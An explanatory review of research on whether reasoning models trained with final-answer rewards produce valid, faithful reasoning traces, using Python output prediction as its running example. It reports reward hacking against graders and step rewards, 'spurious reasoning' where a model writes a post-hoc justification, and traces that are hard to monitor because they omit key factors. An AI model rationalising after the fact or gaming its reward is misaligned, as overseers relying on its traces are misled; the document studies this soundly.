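# Do reasoning models trained on final answers trace code execution correctly?

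## Predicting program output, and what makes a reasoning trace valid

A language model is a program that continues text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. For a mathematics problem, the trace contains equations and attempts at a solution. For a question about a computer program, it usually describes the program running step by step, including the values of the variables as they change. Many developers train these models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Such training may or may not also make the intermediate steps correct, and programs are one of the few subjects where anyone can check this exactly.

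Output prediction makes this possible. The task is to state what a program returns for a given input without running it. We can use the following Python function as an example.

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= 1
    return total > 3
```

The function starts `total` at 0, adds each even number, subtracts 1 for each odd number, and returns whether `total` is greater than 3. On the input [4, 3, 2], `total` becomes 4, then 3, then 5, so the function returns True. Suppose a model skips the subtraction. Its trace gives 4, 4, 6, where the last two values are wrong, but it still answers True because 6 is also greater than 3. A response with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step is called a flawed positive.

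### CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench

Most studies of output prediction draw their programs from two collections. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built one of them, *CRUXEval*, which contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. They gave Code Llama 34B, a code model from Meta, the name of a function in Python's standard library (69 names in all, 47 of them string operations) and asked for a new function that used it, along with five test inputs. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs. They then filtered out anything with floating-point numbers, imports, randomness, side effects or more than trivial arithmetic, and drew the 800 at random from the rest. They wanted programs that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without pen and paper. Python scores each prediction by running an assertion that the function returns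 the predicted output for the given input.

GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, scored 63% when it answered directly and about 82% when prompted to write out its steps first. Gu and colleagues estimated that the choice of these particular 800 functions adds around 1.5 percentage points of noise to a model's score, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024), a broader benchmark built from programming contests, tests output prediction on human-written programs in one of its four parts, called "code execution". Jain and colleagues started with about 2,000 correct solutions that users had submitted to the contest site LeetCode. They filtered out programs with too many steps or too much numerical work, which left 479 samples from 85 problems. Each problem has a release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems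 newer than its training data. But every problem in the benchmark's first release was published by May 2024, so evaluators can't do this for a model trained in 2026.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses both sets, points out that CRUXEval functions have the generic name `f`, while LiveCodeBench programs have meaningful names and more complex structure, such as nested functions and external libraries. The names matter for traces because a model that sees a function called `is_palindrome` can work out what it should return without following the code.

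Models now score high on both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 7 billion parameters for the task, and it reached 91.1% on CRUXEval and 86.5% on LiveCodeBench. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four general reasoning models of that year on a separate set of 427 programs and measured scores of 85% to 98%. When nearly all outputs are right, we can no longer use the output alone to distinguish a model that follows programs from one that often reaches the right answer another way.

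### Rewarding the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known published recipe for training a reasoning model. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a fixed rule checks the final answer of each one. For mathematics, the rule compares a number in a box with the reference, and for programming, it runs test cases. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others for the same question, then makes the text of the better-scoring answers more likely and that of the worse-scoring ones less likely. A second reward of equal weight checks only format, chiefly whether the reasoning is between the designated tags. Neither reward checks the content of the reasoning.

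DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning steps unrewarded. The usual alternative was to train a second neural network to grade answers or steps, but DeepSeek's researchers had observed that in large-scale training the model learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking. Retraining the grader also takes a lot of compute. The first model DeepSeek trained without such a grader improved its final-answer accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

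For the function above, this recipe can reward faulty traces. Suppose that of 16 traces for [4, 3, 2], nine run 4, 3, 5, five skip the subtraction and run 4, 4, 6, and two end in False. The first two groups earn the same reward, so training reinforces the five faulty traces as much as the nine that did the subtraction. It also reinforces the faulty step itself, because this kind of training spreads the reward evenly over every token (word or word fragment) of the response, as Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*.

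Outcome reward can still correct the error, but only if training includes inputs where the error changes the answer. If S is the sum of the even numbers in the list and k is the number of odd ones, the true total is S − k and the faulty total is S, so the two outputs differ exactly when 3 < S ≤ 3 + k. With a single odd number in the list, this leaves only S = 4. For example, the error changes the answer on [4, 3], where the true total is 3 and the faulty total is 4, but not on [4, 3, 2] or [10, 7, 8]. How often a wrong step survives training therefore depends a good deal on the questions in the training set.

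How much a correct answer reveals about the trace also depends on how many different computations end in the same output. If the function had returned `total` itself, 6 would have been wrong and the faulty traces would not have been rewarded. When a function returns only True or False, random guessing is right about half the time. CRUXEval contains such cases, and Gu and colleagues describe two with only two possible answers on which GPT-4, writing out its steps, was consistently wrong while other models sometimes answered correctly. Correct answers in those cases are weak evidence of which model follows code better. The problem remains even with a larger range of answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic arithmetic problems whose answers run from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 scores about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of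 multiplications makes the final result 0.

The example is made up, but the pattern occurs in real outputs. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows a response from a model trained with a competing method. The model lists the permutations of the string "hrf" incorrectly in its second step but still reaches the correct final output.

### Validity, step accuracy, coherence and faithfulness

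In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace valid when its steps are locally correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. For output prediction, the rules are those of the programming language, so a trace is valid when every checkable step is correct for the given program and input. Any incorrect checkable step makes the whole trace invalid, as in the trace 4, 4, 6.

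Step accuracy, the graded counterpart, is the share of checked intermediate values that match those produced by the interpreter, the software that runs the code. Here it is one in three, but that figure depends on the scoring convention. The last step, 4 + 2 = 6, is correct addition from a wrong starting value. A scorer who compares every value with the interpreter's counts two errors, while a scorer who judges each step given the previous step's result counts one. Two studies may therefore report different step accuracies for the same model behavior.

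Matching values do not guarantee a valid trace either. For example, a model might read the `else` branch as "set the total to the current number". On [4, 3, 2] it would write 4, then 3, then 5, and every value would match the interpreter because the correct result of the second step, 4 − 1, happens to equal the 3 in the list. But the rule it used for that step is wrong. Puduppully and colleagues guard against one version of this error in their arithmetic problems. Their checker tests which quantities each step reads, and it rejects a step that reads the wrong quantity even if that quantity holds the same number as the right one. It does not test the operation that combines the quantities, so a trace can pass as valid and still end in a wrong answer. In practice, what "valid" means depends on what the checker tests.

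Coherence is a weaker property than validity. A coherent trace contains no visible local error: its arithmetic is correct, each value has a source, and no step contradicts the one before. Samineni and colleagues introduced trace coherence as a stand-in for validity on mathematics problems where nobody could check full validity at scale, and they state that coherence is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Papers define coherence differently. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) requires only that every step refer to a value from the question or an earlier step, and it tests the arithmetic separately. Samineni and colleagues also count a missing necessary step as an error, so a judge who noticed the skipped subtraction would mark 4, 4, 6 as incoherent under their definition. The trace passes under the narrower definition because the error is visible only when the trace is compared with the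 program.

The table applies the narrower reading, together with a check of the arithmetic, to five possible responses on [4, 3, 2].

| Steps written | Answer | Values matching the interpreter | Coherent | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 5 | True (right) | 3 of 3 | yes | yes |
| 4, 4, 6, with the subtraction skipped | True (right) | 1 of 3 | yes | no |
| 4, 3, 5, with the total "set to" 3 at the second step | True (right) | 3 of 3 | yes | no |
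| 4, 3, 6, with 3 + 2 given as 6 | True (right) | 2 of 3 | no | no |
| 4, 3, 5 | False (wrong) | 3 of 3 | no | no |

Faithfulness has no column because it can't be judged from the trace alone. A trace is faithful when it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the prompt influences the answer through the trace in faithful reasoning, while in unfaithful reasoning there is a direct shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace. A model might settle on True at once because the list is mostly even numbers, and then write 4, 3, 5 without using those values to reach its answer. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. A model might also have actually skipped the subtraction and compared 6 with 3, in which case 4, 4, 6 is invalid but faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful traces,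 tells its judges that a chain can be factually correct at every step and still be an explanation composed after the fact.

Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. The True-or-False output complicates this test too. Changing the second value from 3 to 4 should not change even a perfectly faithful model's answer, since both values lead to True, so the tester has to change it to something like 0, which makes the final total 2 and the answer False. A more sensitive test checks the next step instead of the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes stepwise reasoning, where the next value follows from the value just written, from skip-step reasoning, where it follows from the original input. If the 3 in the trace is replaced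 with 10, a stepwise model writes 12 next, whereas a skip-step model still writes 5. The same paper notes that without some such intervention, a consistent chain looks identical to a rationalisation. Different tests of faithfulness can also give divergent results on the same data, according to earlier findings cited in *Lie to Me* (2026).

### What an interpreter can and cannot check

Code is a good place to study validity because anyone can easily record a program's execution trace, the sequence of values and branches that the interpreter goes through, and so get an indisputable record of every step. Gu and colleagues noted when they built CRUXEval that each step of a reasoning trace corresponds to an operation with a known result, so one can pinpoint where the reasoning failed. Most mathematics has no comparable record. To get beyond final-answer rewards for proofs, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025)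 had to train a second model as a verifier, and then add a further check because the verifier reported faults that were not there.

For code, the interpreter can take the verifier's place, which makes it practical to use step rewards, meaning training rewards for individual intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues insert print statements into a program, have the model predict what each would print, and reward each prediction that matches the real run. They argue that final-answer training rewards any path to the right output equally, and that step rewards effectively remove the possibility of reaching a right answer through flawed reasoning. The second claim is too strong for their own design because, to keep traces short, they allow no print statements inside loops and record a variable only after the loop ends. In the example function, the only informative check would be whether the total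 after the loop is 5. The trace 4, 4, 6 fails this check, but the trace 4, 4, 5, which skips the subtraction and then miscalculates 4 + 2 as 5, would pass despite its wrong second value. *ExecVerify* (2026), which also uses stepwise rewards, gives an example of the errors such rewards should prevent, in which a model trained only on inputs and outputs failed to evaluate a condition inside a loop and described steps that the program never executes.

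Another way to use the interpreter is to check a model's answers to direct questions about the run. In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a given line executes, what value and type a variable has after it, which line comes next, and what the program returns. Models of the time averaged 44.4% on these questions, and their answers were often inconsistent. A model could name the next line correctly but be wrong about the variable that determines it. This shows that a model can predict the output correctly while misjudging how the program reaches it. It does not show what was in any reasoning trace, since each answer came from a separate question.

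The trace a reasoning model writes is much harder to grade. A model could reasonably write any of the following about [4, 3, 2].

- "The evens sum to 6, minus one for the odd number, so 5." This is correct, yet the value 6 appears nowhere in the execution trace, and a checker that lines up values in order would report an error.
- "After the loop the total is comfortably above 3." This is correct as well, and contains no value to check.
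- "4, then 4. Wait, 3 is odd, so subtract 1: 3, then 5." One value is wrong, and the model withdraws it two words later.

Whether the last of these traces is valid depends on whether we grade everything the model wrote or only the line of reasoning it ended up with. Such traces are common. DeepSeek's researchers report that the word "wait" suddenly appeared more often in their model's reflections at one point in training.

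There are two ways around this difficulty, and both have drawbacks. The first is to force the model into a fixed format, as Wang and colleagues do, and check every value exactly. The result describes the model in that format, and the format can change the outcome. *CWM* (2025) is an openly released code model that can either predict execution traces in a fixed notation or reason about a program in ordinary language. Its report includes one program for which only the fixed notation gave the right output, and a complicated statement for which only ordinary language did. The second way is to leave the trace as it is and have people or another model interpret it. Abdollahi and colleagues labelled by hand the traces that ended in wrong answers, and one of their nine classes of error covers statements the model skipped. Nwadike and colleagues accept grading by rubric where no mechanical check exists,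 but ask readers to treat it as weaker evidence.

### Reading traces to debug and to monitor

People already rely on these traces. Chen and colleagues describe how a programmer debugs by checking whether the suspicious line runs, looking at the variables before and after it, and then looking at the line that follows. A reasoning trace appears to supply all of this. But someone who wants to know why `total` came out as 5 and not 6, and who reads the trace 4, 4, 6, will find no subtraction and look for the cause elsewhere. The correct final answer makes this worse because it gives the reader a reason to trust the steps. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point about agents that use tools, where one wrong intermediate step can spoil later actions even if the answer happens to be right.

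Traces are also used for monitoring. Developers and outside evaluators read them, or have another model read them, for signs that a system is cheating on its task or planning something it should not. Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the raw traces of a large group of agents to draw conclusions about coordination among them. Monitoring first requires faithful traces. A monitor can use a trace that shows a mistake the model really made, but not a flawless trace that has no connection to the model's computation. Faithfulness may still not be enough. *Lie to Me* mentions work in which models appear faithful but remain hard to monitor because they leave key factors out of what they write.

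Validity is therefore not quite the property that monitors want, but an interpreter can measure it, and it sometimes provides evidence about the property they do want. Suppose the example function returned `total` itself, and a model wrote 4, 4, 6 and then answered 5. The answer doesn't follow from the written steps, so the trace cannot be a full record of how the model reached it. We can't infer this in the True-or-False version, because True follows from the wrong steps as well as from the right ones.

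## What rewarding only the final answer does to the steps: theory and tests in mathematics

The score that GRPO gives each response in a group is called the advantage, and its sign decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. If r is the response's reward, μ is the mean reward in its group and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, the advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

In the simplest case, r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Of the 16 example traces for [4, 3, 2], fourteen end in True and get a reward of 1, so μ is 0.875 and σ is about 0.33. Each of the fourteen gets an advantage of +0.38, and each of the two that end in False gets −2.65.

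Every token in a response shares this number. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the formula with an index for the token's position, but nothing on the right-hand side depends on it. The update weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote the response, and clips that weight to limit how far a single update can go, but neither operation distinguishes a correct step from a wrong one. In the trace 4, 4, 6, the wrong second value gets the same +0.38 as the correct 3 in a valid trace. If one of the two responses that ended in False had first written 4, 3, 5, all three correct values would get −2.65.

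When every response in a group is right, σ is 0 and there is no usable advantage. So once a model always answers True on [4, 3, 2], it can learn nothing more from that question through outcome reward, even if a third of its traces still skip the subtraction.

### Why valid traces can still gain

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding only the final answer still favours correct reasoning on average, because correct reasoning leads to right answers more often and so is rewarded more. "Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, is the usual name for training against a rule that checks the answer.

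For a given question, let p be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, α the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. The main assumption, which Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior, is that α is greater than β. They believe pretraining gives the model enough knowledge and logic for sound reasoning to make a right answer more likely. They also assume that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, they prove that correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect traces a negative one, so the next update raises p.

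The proof is short. The mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. A correct trace earns α on average and an incorrect one earns β, and their distances from the mean are

α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

β − μ = −p(α − β)

Since α is greater than β, the first line is positive and the second is negative. Dividing by σ changes their sizes but not their signs.

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the traces for a question are valid and always end in the right answer, while the other 60% are invalid and end in the right answer 25% of the time. The mean reward is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, and σ is about 0.50, so a right answer has an advantage of about +0.90 and a wrong answer about −1.11. Valid traces always get +0.90, while invalid traces average about −0.60 because they get +0.90 only a quarter of the time. Training therefore makes valid traces more common, as the theorem predicts.

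However, the invalid traces that end in right answers also get +0.90. They start at 15% of all traces and become more common along with the valid ones. The table continues the example, assuming for simplicity that each update multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage.

| Wrong answers | Valid traces | Invalid traces with right answers | β | Average advantage of valid traces | Lead over invalid traces |
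|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.25 | +0.90 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 65% | 25% | 0.71 | +0.33 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 72% | 27% | 0.96 | +0.10 | 0.36 |

Validity rises from 40% to about 73% and then stops, because no wrong answers remain and σ has fallen to 0. Flawed positives make up 27% of the right answers throughout. The theorem holds at every stage, but p can rise without reaching 1.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as the model loses spurious correlations and mistaken knowledge, which would widen the gap between α and β and speed up progress. In the illustration, however, β rises, because the reward strengthens the invalid traces that happen to reach the right answer and weakens the others. For β to fall, the model would have to learn from other questions, where the same bad step leads to a wrong answer. This can happen in a real network, because all questions share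 the same parameters. A model that skips the subtraction loses reward on [4, 3], and what it learns there may carry over to [4, 3, 2]. But the theorem treats each question separately, so it does not show how much carries over, and Wen and colleagues say that it guarantees nothing about generalisation.

The Logic Prior can also fail. On [4, 3, 2], a trace that skips the subtraction and makes no other mistake always ends in True, so it does as well as a valid trace. Even where α exceeds β overall, one kind of invalid trace may reach the right answer nearly every time, because β is an average over many kinds. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce incorrect traces when a model has biases or factual errors from pretraining. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that this kind of training is "uniquely structured to incentivize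 logical integrity", while the 2026 abstract says only that it can encourage correct reasoning.

A weak starting model causes a different problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) models reasoning as a sequence of choices about which subtask to do next. If the base model is poor, a correct early choice may not lead to a correct final answer often enough to earn more reward, and training can settle on a worse solution. In the theorem's terms, α is then too low. For example, a model that subtracts correctly but often makes mistakes afterward would get little credit for the subtraction.

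### Spurious reasoning as an optimal policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. A policy is the model's rule for choosing the next token. If only the final answer earns reward, all policies that always reach the right answer are equally optimal, whatever steps they write on the way.

Xu writes the true goal as the sum of an outcome reward and a process reward for valid and faithful reasoning, then considers a model trained only on the outcome reward. Suppose this model sometimes reaches a point where one possible next token is as good for the final answer as any other, and better for the process than the model's average choice. Xu proves that the model's policy is then strictly worse than it could be for the true goal, although it is optimal for the reward used in training. One result is what Xu calls spurious reasoning, in which a "clever slacker" model recalls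 or guesses the answer and then writes a plausible justification that had no part in producing it.

This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' theorem, which gives the direction of an update from a particular starting point. Xu's result describes what can remain once the outcome reward can't rise any further. In the illustration, the share of valid traces rises at each training step, and the final mixture of 73% valid and 27% flawed traces is optimal under the outcome reward. Xu's proposition shows that an optimal model can still reason badly, but not how often training produces such a model.

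Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and Xu notes that among tied policies, this penalty selects the one closest to that model. In the illustration, the closest policy that always gives the right answer keeps valid and flawed traces in their original proportion of 40 to 15. The starting model would then largely determine how many flawed positives remain.

Xu also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward is enough to break a tie, and that behaviour can then change abruptly. A small bonus for correct steps could therefore have a large effect, and so could a small length penalty, which Xu recommends for making reasoning more efficient. But by the same logic, a length penalty would favour a trace that leaves out a necessary step, as long as the answer stays right.

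### CoT-Pass@K and the judge behind it

The theory leaves open how many right answers come from wrong reasoning in practice, and whether training reduces that number. To find out, Wen and colleagues had to modify the standard measure, Pass@K, which is the probability that at least one of K sampled responses has the right final answer. Yue and colleagues had found earlier that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions on this measure when K is large. They concluded that training makes the model find good answers sooner, without adding reasoning paths that the base model lacked. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, reporting that training changes the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

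Wen and colleagues respond that base models catch up partly by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right answer at least once. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if the answer is right and a judge also approves the chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. For example, if 10 of 100 responses have the right answer but only 2 of those have approved reasoning, Pass@10 is 67% and CoT-Pass@10 is 19%.

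The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, an open recipe based on GRPO. The base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and it did not improve on the base model on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. In one published case from AIME 2024, the base model assumes a rhombus is a square and still gets the right answer.

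The judge was another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It checked each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for traces that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. Requiring all three would greatly reduce false approvals if the checks made independent mistakes, but three runs of the same model on the same trace are likely to miss the same errors. The researchers also inspected cases by hand, especially problems where the base model sometimes had the right answer but the judge approved none of its reasoning. This inspection supports the judge's rejections, but it is weaker evidence about errors in the traces the judge approved, which matter more for the claim that the trained model reasons correctly.

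Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They took 720 solutions with correct final answers from two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and damaged them with simple text edits. One edit replaced a single number in the middle of the solution with a close but wrong one and kept the final answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. Two larger judges also accepted both versions at the same rate, 93% for one judge and 98% for the other. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The larger judges did reject many solutions whose final answer was wrong, but Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most of those too.

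The audit doesn't show that the judge misses every kind of bad reasoning, because one wrong number in a long solution, which the later steps then ignore, is closer to a typing error than to a false assumption about a rhombus. Requiring the judge's approval did lower scores substantially on the older Qwen2.5 models, where Pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by 19.7 percentage points on average, compared with only 4.1 points on newer models. The comparison on AIME is reasonable evidence that the base model made more gross errors on its way to right answers than the trained model did, but poor evidence that the trained model's individual steps are correct. This is a serious limitation for program tracing, where one wrong intermediate value makes a trace invalid. Work on small models that solve mazes avoids the problem, since a program can check every step.

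Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training themselves to track changes over time, which took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs. Their model reached about 44% on AIME 2024, compared with the 50% that DAPO's developers reported. The average share of right answers with approved reasoning rose steadily on both easy and hard training questions. In the illustration this share stays constant, so the model probably did transfer what it learned from one question to another. Progress then reached a limit implied by the GRPO formula, which gives no advantage when every answer in a group is right. After 400 steps the model answered most of the fully learned questions correctly nearly every time, yet the median share of those right answers with approved reasoning was still only about 0.7. The researchers conclude that answer-based reward alone may never remove the remaining errors.

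The same judge produced these figures, so the improvement may instead mean that the model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge can find no error, as Wen and colleagues point out. Their last experiment partly avoids the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of training and tested the copies on AIME. Traces from later stages produced better models, and traces from the end of training produced a copy about as accurate as DAPO-Qwen-32B. But traces in which the judge had found errors also became better training data as training went on. A trace's usefulness for learning is therefore not the same as its validity, and the test measures only answers.

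#### The coding results

The 2026 version of the paper also covers code. Wen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, with two models that other teams had trained further from it by reinforcement learning. AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher Pass@K than the starting model on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench tested. Skywork-OR1-7B also had a higher Pass@K on the latest version for K up to 1,024, and its advantage at large K came from medium and hard problems. But in mathematics, a Skywork model trained from the same starting model had no clear lead at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. The researchers suspect that the starting model had already learned most of the mathematics it could gain from answer-based reward.

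No one judged the reasoning in the coding tests, where the task was to write a program. Wen and colleagues consider plain Pass@K reliable for this task because the program has to run and pass its tests, which makes guessing unlikely. That argument is sound for writing programs, but it doesn't extend to output prediction, where a model can often guess the answer. The coding results show that reinforcement learning can improve the programs a model writes, but they don't measure whether it traces execution more accurately.

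### Flawed positives during training

Ding and colleagues counted flawed positives directly. Before doing any reinforcement learning of their own, they sampled responses to the DAPO mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They used Qwen3-32B to check each response with a right answer for a logically invalid step. It flagged 20% to 40% of these responses, depending on which model wrote them.

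They next sorted the problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were most common on problems that the model rarely got right. But when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy kept rising while the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. The difference between hard and easy problems at one moment therefore didn't predict how the flawed share would change as the model improved.

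The illustration predicts a constant share, although its 27% is close to 30% only by coincidence, since its numbers are invented. A constant share is less encouraging than the steady improvement that Wen and colleagues observed. The two experiments used different model sizes and different judges, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

More is known about this judge than about the one behind CoT-Pass@K. On a set of right answers with known labels, 85.1% of the responses that Qwen3-32B marked as flawed really were flawed, and it found 90.8% of all the flawed ones. The false flags and missed flaws nearly cancel out, so if the same rates held during training, a measured share of 30% would mean a true share of about 28%. The rates may not hold, because the responses in training come from a different model and the 85.1% depends on the share of responses that are flawed.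 Still, the judge's errors are unlikely to account for most of the 30%.

Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, uses a smaller judge during training to reduce the reward for flawed positives, which are right answers with flawed reasoning. A flawed positive earns 0, a right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, and a wrong answer earns −1. In the illustration's starting group of 40% valid, 15% flawed and 45% wrong responses, the mean reward is −0.05, so a flawed positive gets an advantage of +0.05 and a valid trace gets +1.14. Once valid traces outnumber wrong answers, the mean rises above 0 and flawed positives get a negative advantage. The researchers designed it this way because they believe flawed positives help at first, when the model can hardly solve the problem. In an earlier trial, they treated flawed positives as wrong answers from the start, and the model improved more slowly early on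 but ended up better than with ordinary outcome reward.

The table gives the share of right answers with flawed reasoning for Qwen2.5-32B after training with outcome reward alone and after training with FAPO. People also checked 20 right answers in each case.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward, model judge | FAPO, model judge | Outcome reward, people | FAPO, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
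| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, so its much higher rates are what we would expect if flawed positives are more common when answers are easier to guess. The human counts are similar to the judge's figures for ordinary training, which is some reassurance about the judge. But they are too small to confirm that FAPO reduces flawed reasoning, since the total falls only from 15 of 60 to 9 of 60. A weakness of the model judge's figures is that FAPO partly trains the model to satisfy the same judge that later evaluates it, because Qwen3-32B supplied the labels for training the smaller judge.

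Accuracy improved along with the reasoning, rising from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 28.6% to 33.6% on LiveCodeBench. When Ding and colleagues instead scored responses by the proportion of steps before the first error, the model began to write only the steps it was confident about. Reward hacking of this kind led DeepSeek to leave the steps unrewarded.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares outcome reward with step rewards in small models on mathematics problems. A reward that was 90% step-based and 10% outcome-based gave the highest trace validity, but at 0.60 it still left many traces invalid. Outcome reward alone gave shorter traces whose steps matched the reference solutions less closely. The analysis of reasoning quality uses only 45 questions, so a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.14.

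### Coherence and recovery on school mathematics

GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, which makes it closer to program tracing than competition mathematics is. Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B on it with GRPO and used GPT-4o to check the traces for false premises, wrong or missing rules, bad arithmetic and badly formatted answers. A trace with none of these errors counted as coherent.

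On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its right answers came with a coherent trace. The study assesses coherence only when the answer is right, and the base model got all of these problems wrong, so its figure of 0% is not a meaningful comparison. On problems that both models solved, which allow a fairer comparison, the trained model's traces were coherent more often than the base model's, up to 96% of the time.

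The judge, GPT-4o, is the weakest part of the study. The researchers tested it on responses that people had labelled, 25 for each of the four types of error and 100 without errors, and it was right 57.8% of the time. If this is accuracy over the whole set, a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50%. Some of the mistakes concern only the type of error or the format of the answer, so GPT-4o may be better at detecting errors than the figure suggests. Even so, its labels are too noisy to support a precise figure such as 96%.

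Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO made traces more locally coherent, but that local coherence isn't the same as validity. The second claim is correct, but it follows from their definitions. They never measured validity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coherent traces were valid or how GRPO affected validity. It gives moderate support to the idea that traces with right answers contained fewer visible errors after training.

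Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested what happens when a model is deliberately taught bad reasoning before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions into which they had inserted errors such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, in 360 configurations plus one without errors. Some configurations paired a wrong trace with the right answer, in effect teaching the model flawed positives. Fine-tuning on fully corrupted data reduced average accuracy from about 44% to 14%. GRPO then raised it to about 60% regardless of the corruption, and the worst configuration ended only 1.8 points below the model that had started from correct solutions.

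This seems to contradict the conclusion that the starting model's habits determine what remains, but there are two possible explanations. One is that in multi-step arithmetic with a numerical answer, most wrong steps lead to a wrong answer, so β is low and outcome reward strongly discourages the errors. Wen and colleagues' argument works best in this situation. The other is that the models recovered their right answers without fully repairing their traces. The accuracy results can't show which is correct, because Misra and colleagues didn't measure whether the steps had become valid after training. Another reason for caution is their finding that fine-tuning on only eight three-line examples with wrong sums, before GRPO, led to 69.3% accuracy, more than fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions. The examples seem to have taught the model what a response should look like, and the rest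 of the improvement seems to have come from GRPO.

### When the answer does not depend on the steps

All of this assumes that better steps lead to better answers. If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the trace, a valid trace is no more likely to end in a right answer than an invalid one. Then α equals β, and outcome reward does not favour valid traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that this is often close to true. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic answer checks.

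To measure whether the answer depends on the trace, the researchers cut the trace off after each token and had the model answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its eventual answer near the beginning of the trace as at the end, the trace contributed little. This measure needs no judge because it uses the model's own probabilities. Measured this way, dependence on the trace fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, close to no dependence. When the researchers trained the model to answer without reasoning, it did about as well on the tasks where the trace had contributed little.

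They also tested whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace. They removed the answer and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without it. If the two results agreed, the trace contained enough information by itself. Agreement became less common on 17 tasks. The test is lenient because a trace can pass while leaving out necessary steps, so a low score is a bad sign. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

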